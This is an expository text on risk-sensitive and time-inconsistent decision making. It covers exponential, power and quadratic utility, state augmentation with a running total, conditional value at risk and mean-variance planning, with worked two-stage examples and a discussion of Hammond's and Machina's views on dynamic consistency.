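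Suppose wealth reaches 130 after five years. Under the original plan, the investor still aims to finish above 100, which takes a reserve of 90.48, leaves a surplus of 39.52 and puts 49.4 in the risky asset. An investor who evaluates afresh wants to finish above 130, which takes a reserve of 117.63 and leaves a surplus of 12.37. This investor holds only 15.5 of the risky asset, less than a third of the planned amount. An investor who kept 100 as the reference point throughout would have no reason to depart from the plan.

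Björk, Khapko and Murgoci (2016), in *Time Inconsistent Stochastic Control in Continuous Time*, give two reasons why Bellman's principle fails for their general class of criteria. The first is that the present state appears in the utility function, and the second is that the criterion includes a nonlinear function of an expected value, as in a variance. Remembering past reward does not help in the first case, because the investor already knows that reward and has changed the criterion in response.

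If the reference point is exactly current wealth x, then X_T − x is the gain still to come, and the third reading gives the same choices as remaining-return evaluation. The two differ when habits adjust only partly. Suppose the agent in the two-stage example maximises the expected value of √(X_T − hx), where h is a fixed share. The agent starts with nothing, so its first self still plans to gamble after receiving 100. The later self then behaves as though it had collected 100(1 − h), and it abandons the gamble only if this amount is below 2.25, which requires h to be greater than 0.9775.

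### Merton's investor

In finance, power utility is a standard example of a criterion that works well with dynamic programming. The economist Robert Merton solved the best-known problem of this kind in 1969. In the simplest version, an investor divides wealth between a bank account and a risky asset to maximise the expected power utility of wealth at a fixed final date.

Past gains affect the result only through current wealth, which is already part of the state. The investor's later selves apply the same utility function to the same final wealth, so they evaluate total return without keeping a separate record. Björk and Murgoci treat this as the standard case, in which Bellman's principle holds for any utility function F(X_T). The principle fails for the habit investor, who trades in the same market, because F then also depends on x.

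Merton's solution has a further property that depends on power utility. Let d be the fraction of wealth x in the risky asset, and try a value function of the form V = k(t)xᵖ/p. Every term in the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation then contains xᵖ. With the same two assets as before, the investor is left to maximise

0.05d − ½(1 − p)(0.04)d²,

so the best fraction is 1.25/(1 − p). With U(x) = −1/x, where p = −1, the investor keeps 62.5 per cent of wealth in the risky asset at every date and every level of wealth. Square-root utility is much less cautious, and the investor borrows to hold 250 per cent. The investor with exponential utility, by contrast, held a fixed amount of 1.25/a whatever happened to wealth.

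### Factorisation over products

Wealth disappears from Merton's rule by the same algebra that makes past reward disappear under exponential utility, with multiplication in place of addition. If w is current wealth and R is the factor by which it will grow, then

(wR)ᵖ = wᵖ · Rᵖ.

The investor knows w, so E[U(wR) | h] = wᵖ · E[U(R) | h], where h is the history. Because wᵖ is positive and the same for every plan, an investor who forgot past growth and judged plans only by future growth would rank them in the same order. Logarithmic utility has the same property, because ln(wR) = ln w + ln R and ln w is the same for every plan.

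No other increasing utility functions have this property. If we write wealth as x = exp(v), multiplying wealth by a constant adds a constant to v. Utility as a function of v must then satisfy the functional equation from the previous section, whose solutions are straight lines and exponentials. In terms of x, these are logarithms and powers respectively.

Bäuerle and Rieder (2014), in *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, give a version in discrete steps. A gambler plays a fixed number of independent games, and before each one chooses what fraction of her capital to bet. She doubles the stake if she wins and loses it otherwise. If g is the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, and g is above 1, a risk-averse gambler with power utility should bet the fraction

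(gᵐ − 1)/(gᵐ + 1), where m = 1/(1 − p).

With a 60 per cent chance of winning, g is 1.5. Under square-root utility, m is 2 and the gambler bets 38.5 per cent of her capital each time, compared with 20 per cent under logarithmic utility. In both cases the fraction does not depend on her capital or on how many games remain. With square-root utility, each further game multiplies the certainty equivalent by 1.04, so ten games starting from a capital of 100 have a certainty equivalent of 148.

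With exponential utility and a = 0.1, the gambler would bet 2.03 in every game, however much she had. Bäuerle and Rieder obtained this simple rule only by letting her borrow, because a fixed stake can exceed her capital.

A planner with power utility can ignore past growth only if the available gambles grow in proportion to wealth. The two-stage example does not meet this condition, since its stakes of 4 and 10 stay the same when the agent gets richer. With exponential utility, a planner can ignore past reward only if the gambles do not depend on wealth.

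### Adding past reward to the state

When the rewards form a sum, the planner can keep dynamic programming by adding the reward collected so far, y, to the state. Let V(t, s, y) be the highest expected utility of the whole return when the planner is in state s at date t and has already collected y. After the last date nothing remains to collect, so V(T, s, y) = U(y). At every earlier date,

V(t, s, y) = max over d of E[ V(t+1, s′, y + r) | s, d ].

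The planner now receives only one reward, U(y), at the end, and maximises its expected value. This is an ordinary decision problem, so the original proof of the Bellman recursion applies without requiring any special property of U. David Kreps outlined the idea in 1977 under the name "summary space".

In the two-stage example, V at the second stage is the larger of √(y + 4) and the average of √(y + 10) and √y. The planner takes the sure 4 when y is below 2.25 and gambles when y is above 2.25. The first-stage value is the average of 10.244 and 2, which is 6.122. Its square is 37.48, the same value found by comparing whole plans. The policy is strongly time consistent under total-return evaluation.

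Bäuerle and Rieder proved that this works for general state and action spaces. Their main results are for costs, and they note that the same method handles rewards. They assume that

- U is continuous and strictly increasing;
- the cost of each step lies between two fixed positive numbers;
- the available actions form a compact set, which changes with the state without sudden gains;
- costs and transition probabilities vary regularly enough with the state and action for a best action to exist.

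The last two conditions hold automatically when there are finitely many states and actions. The best policy then depends only on the date, the current state and the running total. With exponential utility, V is a function of y times a function of s, so the running total is no longer needed and the multiplicative recursion applies again.

If the planner discounts rewards, Bäuerle and Rieder add a second variable z, the discount factor that applies to the next reward as seen from the start. With n steps left, the recursion is

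V_n(s, y, z) = max over d of E[ V_{n−1}(s′, y + zr, bz) | s, d ], with V_0(s, y, z) = U(y).

For a planner who starts at date 0, z equals bᵗ, so it contains the same information as the date. Using z instead of the date allows a single rule in terms of s, y and z to apply at every date of an infinite-horizon problem.

Power utility allows the planner to combine y and z. If G is the remaining return, discounted to the current date, then

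(y + zG)ᵖ = zᵖ · (y/z + G)ᵖ,

so only the ratio y/z matters. It expresses the collected reward in current units, and each step changes it to (y/z + r)/b. Suppose an agent with square-root utility and b = 0.9 collects 1 at date 0 and nothing more until it faces the choice between the sure 4 and the gamble. The collected reward counts as 1/0.9ᵗ at date t, which first exceeds the threshold of 2.25 at date 8. The agent takes the sure 4 if the choice comes earlier and gambles if it comes then or later. (Other discount functions can call for different extra variables.)

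Bäuerle and Rieder describe the discounted power and exponential problems as similar in complexity, because the power problem needs only y/z and the exponential problem needs only z. This slightly understates the complexity of the power problem, because over a finite horizon z takes one known value at each date, while y/z can take as many values as there are different reward histories.

For infinite-horizon discounted problems, they prove that repeated use of the recursion converges to the correct value. The true value lies between the result of ignoring all costs after n steps and the result of assigning the largest possible cost to every later step. The gap between these results shrinks as n grows because later costs have little weight. If no cost exceeds 1 and b is 0.9, everything after the first 50 steps adds at most 0.052 to the discounted total.

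A running total is enough only when the score depends only on the sum of the rewards. Santos, Vital and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, consider a robot that tries to divide its time as evenly as possible between three rooms. The score depends on how often the robot has visited each room, so the planner may have to keep track of the visits, even with an exponential criterion.

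### Power utility over the long run

A planner who cares about the average over a very long period may not need the extra variable. Bäuerle and Rieder consider the certainty equivalent of the total cost, divided by the number of steps. They assume that under every stationary policy the process settles into a single long-run pattern, whatever state it starts in. For cost utilities yᵖ with p at least 1, which make the planner risk-averse or risk-neutral, the lowest long-run average is the same as for a risk-neutral planner, and a stationary policy that is best for expected cost is best for every such p.

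The proof uses the same factorisation. If C is the total cost over n steps, its certainty equivalent is (E[Cᵖ])^(1/p). Dividing this by n gives the certainty equivalent of C/n, because a constant factor passes through the power and its inverse. Under a stationary policy, C/n approaches a fixed number by the law of large numbers, so risk aversion has no effect in the limit. Other policies cannot do better, because a risk-averse certainty equivalent of a cost is never below the expected cost.

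The argument also works for rewards with square-root utility. The machine described earlier, whose good and bad periods tend to come in long runs, has an average reward of 5 per period. Under exponential utility with a = 0.1, its gain was 0.98 per period. Under square-root utility, its certainty equivalent is already about 4.9 per period over 100 periods, and it approaches 5 as the horizon grows.

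The results differ because the variance of the total grows roughly in proportion to the number of periods. Exponential utility penalises each unit of variance equally, so the penalty per period never disappears. Under power utility, absolute risk aversion falls as the total grows, so the penalty on the total stays roughly constant and becomes negligible per period.

Bäuerle and Rieder leave open the case of costs with p between 0 and 1, where the planner likes risk. The certainty equivalent can then be lower than the expected cost, so the last step of the proof fails. Their result also concerns only the limit, so over ten steps a planner with power utility may still need to know the running total.

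### The price of the extra variable

Adding a running total can make the planner's table much larger. If each reward is a whole number from 0 to 10, there are up to 501 possible totals after 50 steps, and the planner may need a separate action for each one in every state. Discounting can enlarge the table further because different histories rarely give the same total. With b = 0.9 and a reward of either 0 or 1 at each step, every sequence of rewards gives a different total, so there are more than 10¹⁵ possible totals after 50 steps. In practice the planner has to use a grid of totals or some other approximation.

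A learner who doesn't know the transition probabilities might also seem to need far more data. Chávez and Li (2026), in *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control*, show that this is largely untrue. They first spread the final payment over the steps, by giving each step the reward

U(y + r) − U(y).

These differences add up to U(total) − U(0), so maximising their expected sum is the same as maximising expected utility. In the two-stage example, an agent who already has 100 gains 0.198 in expected utility from the sure 4 and 0.244 from the gamble. An agent who has nothing gains 2 from the sure 4 and 1.58 from the gamble.

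The learner knows exactly how the running total changes, because it only has to add the latest reward. Just the transitions between the original states are unknown, and each observed transition is informative for every possible total. For a problem with T steps, S states, A actions and costs between 0 and 1, Chávez and Li prove that about

S · A · T⁴ · L²/ε²

observations are enough to find a plan within roughly ε of the best, up to logarithmic factors. Here L is the steepest slope of the utility function. For expected return L is 1, and the bound matches the best possible one. Earlier work on utility functions gave a bound larger by a factor of T³.

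The grid affects only the logarithmic factors, though the learner still has to compute and store values for every grid point. The proof requires nearby totals to have similar values, but the best action can change abruptly, as it does at 2.25 in the example. Chávez and Li therefore replace the best policy with one that shifts gradually between actions and loses very little.

Square-root utility violates their assumption if the total can be zero, because its slope is infinite at zero. An agent that starts with some wealth w₀ > 0 avoids the problem, since the slope of √(w₀ + y) is never above 1/(2√w₀). With w₀ = 1, L is 1/2.

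### Planning with whole return distributions

*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) combines a running total, called *stock*, with the distributional methods described earlier. For each state and stock, its planner stores the distribution of the remaining return. It adds the stock to every outcome and picks the action whose resulting distribution scores highest.

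Marthe and colleagues proved that, without stock, this kind of planning can maximise expected utility only for linear and exponential utility functions. With stock, the planner already counts past reward when comparing actions, so the criterion no longer needs the translation property, though it still needs the independence property. The method can therefore maximise any expected utility over a finite horizon without discounting.

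With discounting, the stock follows the rule (c + r)/b, like Bäuerle and Rieder's ratio. The planner at date t sees the original return multiplied by 1/bᵗ, so the utility function must rank gambles in the same way after this rescaling. Ávila Pires and colleagues show that this requires

U(bx) = αU(x) + (1 − α)U(0) for every x,

for some α between 0 and 1. Positive powers satisfy the equation with α = bᵖ. Exponential utility does not satisfy it.

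For an endless horizon, the guarantee of Ávila Pires and colleagues also requires the utility function to have a bounded slope. This excludes the square root when totals can be near zero, and leaves little beyond functions made of two straight lines that meet at zero. Bäuerle and Rieder's theorem covers the square root because they assume that every step brings at least some fixed positive amount. Ávila Pires and colleagues do not know whether their slope condition is necessary, but they give an example of failure when U jumps. Suppose an agent only wants to maximize its chance of a positive discounted return. At every step it can collect 1 and stop, or wait. Waiting once and then collecting also gives a positive return, so it ties with collecting now. If the agent breaks every tie in favour of waiting, it never collects, although each of its choices looks optimal.

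They also built a learning agent whose neural network takes the stock as an input. In one test, the agent moved around a four-by-four grid with a reward of 2 in one corner and −1 in another. They set its target total by choosing the starting stock.

| Requested return | Average return achieved |
|---|---|
| 7 | 6.95 |
| 3 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 1.01 |
| −2 | −1.85 |
| −8 | −7.87 |

The same trained agent handled all these requests without further learning. Another agent learned to reach a range of specified scores in the video game Pong. To make this work, the experimenters had to vary the starting stock during training.

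The agent was less reliable on other tasks. In one, it had to collect a required amount and then finish quickly. For required amounts of 1, 2 and 3, the best policies take at most 8, 9 and 10 steps, but the agent took about 11 or 12 for each. In another, estimation errors sometimes made all actions look equally good, so the agent moved at random. Its negative stock was divided by the discount factor at every step and became more negative, until no reward the agent could still earn would bring the total back to zero. These tests show that a network can use a running total, but none used power utility.

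### Conditional value at risk

Some criteria need a further search on top of the larger state. The *conditional value at risk* of a return is the average of its worst outcomes, such as the worst half or the worst 5 per cent. It is not an expected utility, but for a worst fraction τ it equals

max over η of { η − (1/τ) E[max(η − R, 0)] },

where R is the whole return and η is a target. For a fixed η, the planner only has to minimise the expected shortfall below the target. This is an expected-utility problem, which a running total is enough to solve. The planner solves it for many values of η and keeps the best.

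Suppose the agent in the two-stage example cares about the worst half of outcomes. Its choice after receiving 100 does not affect that half, so the table compares its options after receiving 0.

| Target η | Score if the agent takes the sure 4 | Score if it gambles |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 4 | 5 |

The sure amount scores higher with a target of 4, but the gamble scores higher with a target of 10. The gamble's score of 5 is the highest for any target, and it equals the average of the 10 and the 0 that make up the worst half of outcomes under that plan. A planner who fixed the target at 4 without searching over other targets would have chosen the wrong action.

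*Risk-Sensitive Q-Learning in Continuous Time with Application to Dynamic Portfolio Selection* (Xie, 2025) applies the same two steps to learning in continuous time. The learner adds the reward collected so far and the running discount to the state, learns the best policy for that larger problem, and then searches over a single number. The method covers a family of criteria including conditional value at risk, the entropic certainty equivalent and mean-variance.

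Xie tested it on a simulated choice between two risky assets, starting with $1 and scoring final wealth by its mean minus half its variance. The learned policy scored 1.437, close to the optimum of 1.453 and well above the 1.217 from always splitting the money equally. The standard deviation of its return was 0.87, about nine times that of the equal split, although Xie describes the extra volatility as slight. The learned policy still scored higher than the equal split because its average return was much higher.

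The agent searches over η once, at the start, and must keep the result at later stages. In the two-stage example, an agent that received 0 and kept the target of 10 would gamble as planned. If it instead recalculated the average of the worst half at that point, the result would be 4 for the sure amount and 0 for the gamble, so it would abandon the plan. Remembering past reward would not prevent this, and the same is true of mean-variance.

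## Mean-variance and quadratic criteria

Investors often score a plan by its expected return minus a penalty for variance:

E[R] − (k/2) Var(R),

where R is the whole return and k sets the size of the penalty. Harry Markowitz proposed trading off mean against variance in 1952, for an investor who makes a single decision. When there are several decisions, later selves may reject the plan that scores best at the start, even if they remember every past reward. It is easy to confuse this criterion with a quadratic utility function, because both depend only on the mean of the return and the mean of its square. Quadratic utility, however, is an expected utility, so under total-return evaluation it has no such problem.

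### Quadratic utility and its target

The utility function u(x) = 6.45x − 0.05x² equals −0.05(x − 64.5)² plus a constant, so the agent wants a total as close as possible to 64.5. In the two-stage example, the agent chooses between a sure 4 and equal chances of 10 and 0, and the expected utilities of the total are as follows.

| Coin adds | Sure 4 | Gamble | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 130 | 124.75 | Sure 4 |
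| 0 | 25 | 29.75 | Gamble |

The agent with square-root utility did the opposite, gambling only after receiving the 100. Below the target, the absolute risk aversion of a quadratic utility function is 1 divided by the distance to the target, so it rises as the agent gets richer. At zero wealth it is 1/64.5, about 0.016, and the quadratic agent gambles. After receiving 100, the quadratic agent is past the target and would rather have less.

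Once the state includes the reward collected so far, backward planning works as it does for power utility, and the agent has no reason to change the plan later. If the agent evaluated only the remaining return, it would use the bottom row of the table in both branches and abandon the plan after receiving 100.

If wealth is linear in the amounts invested, the value function stays quadratic, so the planner needs to store only a few coefficients for each date.

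### Why the tower property fails for a variance

Since Var(R) = E[R²] − (E[R])², the mean-variance score is

E[R − (k/2)R²] + (k/2)(E[R])².

Björk and Murgoci split the criterion in this way. The first term is an expected quadratic utility, which poses no problem for dynamic programming, but the second is the square of an expectation. Let h be what the planner will know at the next date. By the tower property, the average of E[R | h] over h is E[R], but the average of (E[R | h])² is generally larger than (E[R])².

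The law of total variance gives the exact difference:

Var(R) = E[ Var(R | h) ] + Var( E[R | h] ).

The first part is the average variance that remains within each branch, and the second is the variance between the branches' expected returns. Let J be the score at the start and J(h) the score that a later self calculates after learning h. Then

J = E[ J(h) ] − (k/2) Var( E[R | h] ).

For an expected utility, the last term would be missing, and improving the plan in any branch would improve it overall. Here, a change that raises J(h) in one branch can lower J by widening the gap between branches. The self who arrives in a branch ignores this gap because it already knows which branch occurred. More generally, Ni, Si and Zhang (2020) explain in *Handle Time-Inconsistent Optimal Control via Fictitious Game* that the tower property has no nonlinear version, so controllers at different dates have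 different objectives.

Remembering past reward doesn't make the mean-variance criterion time consistent. Adding a known amount to every outcome raises the mean by that amount and leaves the variance unchanged, so policies always rank the same whether they are judged by total or remaining return. In the terms that Marthe and colleagues used, mean-variance has the translation property but lacks independence, while the reverse is true of power utility.

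### The two-stage decision with k = 0.1

There are four plans that do not randomise.

| After 100 | After 0 | Mean | Variance within branches | Variance between branches | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 4 | Gamble | 54.5 | 12.5 | 2,450.25 | −68.64 |
| Sure 4 | Sure 4 | 54 | 0 | 2,500 | −71 |
| Gamble | Gamble | 55 | 25 | 2,500 | −71.25 |
| Gamble | Sure 4 | 54.5 | 12.5 | 2,550.25 | −73.64 |

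The first self wants to take the sure 4 after receiving 100 and to gamble after receiving 0. Gambling after 0 has an expected value of 5 rather than 4, so it narrows the gap between the branches' expected returns from 100 to 99. This reduces the variance between branches by 49.75 and adds only 12.5 to the average variance within them. Gambling after 100 would widen the gap again.

Suppose the coin adds 0. The later self values the gamble at 5 − 0.05 × 25 = 3.75, so it takes the sure 4. This departs from the original plan, even though the later self knows the plan and has the same k as before. If the coin adds 100, the later self takes the sure 4 as planned, since 103.75 is less than 104.

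The two selves conflict whenever k is above about 0.016. Below that, both gamble in both branches. Between 0.016 and 0.08, the later self wants to gamble after receiving 100 and the first self does not. Above 0.08, they disagree about what to do after receiving 0.

A first self who foresees this expects a score of −71. It would give up as much as 2.36 in every outcome to remove the option of a sure 4 after a 0, although gambling at that point adds only 0.5 to the expected return.

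### Embedding the problem in a quadratic one

Without the tower property, the Bellman recursion applied directly to the score cannot find even the first self's best plan. Researchers reported "enormous difficulties" with the investment version in 1971, according to *A Geometric Approach to Multiperiod Mean Variance Optimization*. Li and Ng solved it for an investor who trades at several dates in *Optimal Dynamic Portfolio Selection* (2000), and Zhou and Li solved it for one who trades continuously in *Continuous-Time Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection* (2000). Both solutions embed the problem in a family of quadratic problems that dynamic programming can solve.

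A short calculation shows why this works. For any number m, the square (E[R] − m)² is at least zero, so

(E[R])² ≥ 2m E[R] − m²,

with equality when m = E[R]. Substituting this into the mean-variance score gives

E[R] − (k/2) Var(R) = max over m of { E[ (1 + km)R − (k/2)R² ] − (k/2)m² }.

For a fixed m, the expression in the inner brackets is a quadratic utility with its target at m + 1/k, and the last term is a constant. The planner can therefore solve an ordinary expected-utility problem for different values of m and keep the best result. The search over m plays the same role as the search over η for conditional value at risk.

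In the example, the best plan has a mean of 54.5. The coefficient of R is then 1 + 0.1 × 54.5 = 6.45 and the target is 64.5, which gives the utility function at the start of this section. In its table, the best choices are the sure 4 after 100 and the gamble after 0, as the first self wants. Their expected utilities, 130 and 29.75, average 79.875, and subtracting 0.05 × 54.5² gives the plan's mean-variance value, −68.64.

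The guess m need not be accurate. If it differs from the best plan's mean by e, the resulting plan scores at most (k/2)e² below the optimum. Here, every m between 7 and 107 gives the best plan.

The precommitted mean-variance plan thus maximizes expected quadratic utility with a target fixed at the start. If all later selves kept this target, none would want to change the plan. But a mean-variance self who starts afresh computes a new target. After the coin adds 0, taking the sure 4 gives a mean of 4, so the new target is 14 instead of 64.5, and someone that close to the target has much less reason to gamble.

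The same thing happens to an investor. Suppose cash earns nothing, a risky asset earns an average of 5 per cent a year with a volatility of 20 per cent, k is 0.01 and the horizon is ten years. In the solution to the quadratic problem, the investor holds 1.25 times the gap between the target and the gain so far in the risky asset. The target must also exceed the expected final gain by 1/k = 100. Together, these conditions give a target of 186.8.

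| Gain after five years | Holding under the original plan | Holding if the investor re-optimises |
|---|---|---|
| +100 | 108.5 | 170.9 |
| 0 | 233.5 | 170.9 |
| −100 | 358.5 | 170.9 |

Under the original plan, the investor takes more risk after losses, to get back to the target, and less after gains. An investor who re-optimises moves the target up after gains and down after losses, so past results don't affect the new holding.

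Fixed targets can produce stranger plans. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that a planner who has been unexpectedly lucky may deliberately seek losses to keep the variance small. Suppose the agent in the two-stage example can also throw money away. The first self then wants to keep only 25 of the 104 it would have after a lucky coin, and to gamble after an unlucky one. This lowers the mean to 15 but raises the score from −68.64 to 9.375. A later self holding 104 would have no reason to throw away 79. Here the later self seems merely to have better judgement, since the plan leaves the agent poorer in one branch and no richer in the other.

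### How hard the computation is

Li and Ng's method gives explicit formulas because an investor's wealth responds linearly to the amount invested. General decision processes lack this linearity. According to *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025), researchers still had no efficient way to solve the general finite-horizon problem.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis had explained part of the difficulty by proving that it is NP-hard to decide whether some policy achieves at least a given mean with at most a given variance. A method that always decided this quickly would also give quick methods for a large class of other problems, and most computer scientists believe that no such methods exist.

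Their proof uses the problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. They turn the list into a decision process. With probability 1/2 the process ends at once and pays nothing. Otherwise it visits one state for each number, and in each state the planner chooses whether to gain or lose that amount. Since the process pays nothing half the time, the variance is zero only if the planner's gains and losses also add up to zero. With 3, 5 and 8, the planner can gain the 3 and the 5 and lose the 8. With a long list of large numbers, finding such a split, or showing that there is none, may take an extremely long time.

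This result covers policies that can depend on the running total or the entire history. For Markov policies on the original state, the problem is *strongly* NP-hard, meaning that it stays hard even when all the rewards are small. The proof is a reduction from 3-SAT, which asks whether variables can be set to true or false so that every clause in a list holds, where each clause can be satisfied in three ways. The process first picks a clause at random, and the planner gains or loses 1 by choosing a way to satisfy it. The process then moves to a state for the variable involved, where the planner must cancel that gain or loss. A Markov policy cannot depend on which clause led there, so it must give the variable the same truth value every time.

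Minimising E[R²] is an expected-utility problem, but it must be just as hard as minimising the variance. In both constructions, the total reward R is sometimes zero, so its variance is zero exactly when E[R²] = 0. The first construction is difficult because the number of possible running totals is enormous, and the same difficulty arises for any utility function that needs state augmentation.

If rewards are whole numbers of moderate size, the running total takes few enough values for a computer to list. Mannor and Tsitsiklis then describe a policy by the probability of each combination of date, state, running total and action. Both E[R] and E[R²] are linear in these probabilities, so linear programming can find the smallest E[R²] for any required mean. Subtracting the square of the mean gives the smallest variance for that mean. The running time grows with the size of the rewards, not just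 with their number of digits. Mannor and Tsitsiklis round other rewards to a fine grid and bound the error.

They also showed that a planner can do better by taking earlier rewards into account. Suppose the planner can accept a coin flip that adds 0 or 1 to the total, and can then add another 0 or 1, but the variance of the total must be zero. A planner who remembers the result of the flip can add 1 only after a 0, and so always finishes with 1. A planner who ignores the result cannot remove the variance, and so has to decline the flip and finish with 0.

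Randomising can also help under a variance limit. Suppose one action gives a reward of 0 for sure and another gives a reward with mean 1 and variance 1. A variance limit of 1/2 rules out always choosing the second action, but choosing it with probability 0.29 just meets the limit and gives an expected reward of 0.29. Under the weighted score, randomising between two plans never beats the better of the two, because the variance of a mixture is at least the average of the two variances.

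### Should missed branches count?

After the coin adds 0, the first self's plan makes sense only because the coin could have added 100. Whether the later self should still consider that possibility is part of a longer dispute about criteria that are not expected utilities.

Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, argued that acceptable behaviour should depend only on the consequences that a decision tree makes available, a principle he called *consequentialism*. His consistency condition requires the planner to treat the rest of a tree as a decision problem in its own right. If both conditions hold in every finite tree, the planner's preferences must satisfy independence. Adding a continuity condition makes the planner an expected-utility maximiser.

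The main step uses the same kind of tree as Marthe and colleagues' argument for independence, with a choice between A and B in one branch and C in the other. A planner who prefers A to B and looks only ahead picks A on reaching the branch. This agrees with the original plan only if the planner also preferred the mixture of A and C to the mixture of B and C at the start. Mean-variance violates this condition in the two-stage example. On their own, the sure 4 scores 4 and the gamble scores 3.75, but mixing each equally with a sure 104 reverses the order, with the sure 4's mixture scoring −71 and the gamble's −68.64.

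Many people also violate the independence axiom. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* recounts an example by Howard Raiffa, based on Maurice Allais's paradox. An urn contains 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. An orange ball wins some prize Q. A white ball lets the player choose between $1 million for sure and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Asked in advance, people with the usual preferences choose the sure million if Q is also $1 million, but the gamble if Q is nothing. Once a white ball is drawn, the player can no longer win Q. A player who then considers only what can still happen makes the same choice whatever Q was, and so breaks one of the two plans.

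Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, replied that this argument assumes what it is supposed to prove. Someone whose criterion is not an expected utility evaluates each branch in light of the others. A planning rule that makes this person ignore the other branches partway through imposes the separability that their preferences reject. For Machina, a past risk is gone because the agent has borne it, but it is not "gone in the sense of irrelevant".

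Machina's agent therefore considers the whole original distribution at every later node. After the coin adds 0, it compares complete plans, including the 104 that it would have had after a lucky coin. Gambling scores −68.64 and the sure 4 scores −71, so it gambles as planned, without needing a contract to bind it. Lotito treats the approach as substantially the same as the philosopher Edward McClennen's *resolute choice*, in which a person decides on a plan and then acts on that resolve. For mean-variance, the embedding shows that an agent that has followed its plan needs to remember only the running total and the original target.

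Machina's example of a sensible agent of this kind is a mother with one treat and two children. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. After the toss, the losing child could point out that she still prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat outright, and ask for another toss. She refuses because the child has already had a fair chance.

Hammond can accommodate her by describing the consequences more fully, so that "treat after a fair toss" differs from "treat without a toss". Perea (2025), in *Consequentialism in dynamic games*, follows him in holding that consequences should include everything the decision maker cares about, even what another person would have done. But if the consequence of receiving 0 may include the 100 that the agent missed, the mean-variance agent never faces the same choice in two different trees, and consequentialism no longer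 rules out mean-variance preferences.

Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, found Machina's objection to consequentialism compelling but looked for weaker rules that a sensible planner should still obey. Suppose a commuter has two optimal plans. One is to drive if it rains and bike if it is sunny, and the other is to take the bus if it rains and walk if it is sunny. Under one of their rules, driving if it rains and walking if it is sunny should also be optimal. Otherwise, the commuter cannot decide what to do in the rain without also deciding what to do in the sun.

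For preferences that are continuous and always favour better odds of larger prizes, they proved that this rule is equivalent to *betweenness*, which means that if two gambles are equally good, any mixture of them is just as good. Expected utility has this property, and so do some criteria that can explain Allais's paradox.

Under a mean-variance criterion, an agent's best choice can depend on what it would have done in circumstances that did not occur. Suppose a plan's score is its mean minus k/2 times its variance, with k = 0.1. A sure 3.75 and a gamble with equal chances of 10 and 0 then both score 3.75. Now suppose the agent faces this choice after learning whether it is rainy or sunny, which are equally likely. Taking the sure amount in both kinds of weather scores 3.75, as does gambling in both. Taking the sure amount in the rain and gambling in the sun scores only 3.73, because the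 difference between the two means adds to the variance. The best choice in the rain is therefore whichever one the agent would have made in the sun.

Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, restates his case in terms of foreseeable mistakes, as opposed to bad luck, and explicitly calls preferences of the kind Machina defended irrational. But he decides whether an option is regrettable by looking at what the planner would choose between that option and just one other. Machina's agent would deny that this comparison settles what to do after missing a prize. Gustafsson (2022) defends each axiom of expected utility with "money-pump" arguments, in which an agent who violates the axiom accepts a series of trades that leaves it worse off. In answer to arguments of this type, *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues that if the agent's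 attitude to a risky prospect is itself one of its ends, losing money does not show that the agent has failed by its own standards.

Whether a mean-variance planner should keep its original target after a bad start depends largely on why the planner dislikes variance. Mannor and Tsitsiklis mention a factory process that deposits material on a surface, where the engineer wants a thick layer but also wants all the components to be alike. When one component starts badly, others on the same production line are starting better. A controller that ignored them would make the batch less uniform, so it should keep the original target. An investor with a single pension has no batch to keep uniform, so it is much harder to see why the fortune the investor might have had should affect how much risk to take with the money that is left.

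## Discounting and risk aversion together

Exponential utility lets a planner ignore past reward, and exponential discounting alone lets a planner ignore the date. A planner who uses both can still ignore past reward but must take the date into account, because discounting makes later gambles smaller as seen from the start, and someone with exponential utility is closer to risk-neutral about small gambles than about large ones.

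### Risk aversion that shrinks with the date

Suppose the planner applies U(x) = −exp(−ax) to the whole return, discounted to date 0. At date t, let Y be the reward already collected, also discounted to date 0, and let Z be the reward still to come, discounted to date t. One unit of reward at date t is worth b^t at date 0, so the whole return is Y + b^t Z, and

exp(−a(Y + b^t Z)) = exp(−aY) · exp(−(ab^t)Z).

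The planner knows Y, so the first factor moves outside the expectation as it does without discounting. What remains is exponential utility of Z with risk aversion ab^t in place of a. (It is easy to get the sign of the exponent wrong. Later gambles have smaller stakes when discounted to date 0, so the planner must become less risk-averse with time.)

Write C(X; a) for the entropic certainty equivalent of X at risk aversion a, and V(s; a) for the best value that a planner with risk aversion a can achieve from state s. If the state and action determine r, the recursion is

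V(s; a) = max over d of { r + b · C(V(s′; ab); ab) }.

The values at ab depend in turn on those at ab², and so on. Zhang and colleagues credit S. C. Jaquette, who worked on the problem in the 1970s, with noticing that the best policy might therefore change with the date. Chung and Sobel studied the same criterion in a 1987 article in the *SIAM Journal on Control and Optimization*. They derived the optimality equation for problems with finitely many states, according to *Controlled Markov chains with discounted risk-sensitive criteria* (Avila-Godoy, Brau and Fernandez-Gaucherand, 1997).

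### A plan that changes with the date

Suppose an agent with a = 0.1 and b = 0.9 chooses at every step, forever, between a sure 4 and a gamble that pays 10 or 0 with equal probability. The gambles are independent, so their certainty equivalents add and the agent can judge each step separately.

| Step | Effective risk aversion | Value of the gamble when it is offered | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
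| 0 | 0.1 | 3.80 | Sure 4 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 3.91 | Sure 4 |
| 2 | 0.081 | 4.01 | Gamble |
| 3 | 0.073 | 4.11 | Gamble |
| 10 | 0.035 | 4.57 | Gamble |

The agent takes the sure 4 twice and gambles from then on. This plan is Markov but not stationary, and its certainty equivalent is 43.85, compared with 43.57 for always gambling and 40 for always taking the sure 4. No stationary policy, even a randomised one, does as well as the best plan.

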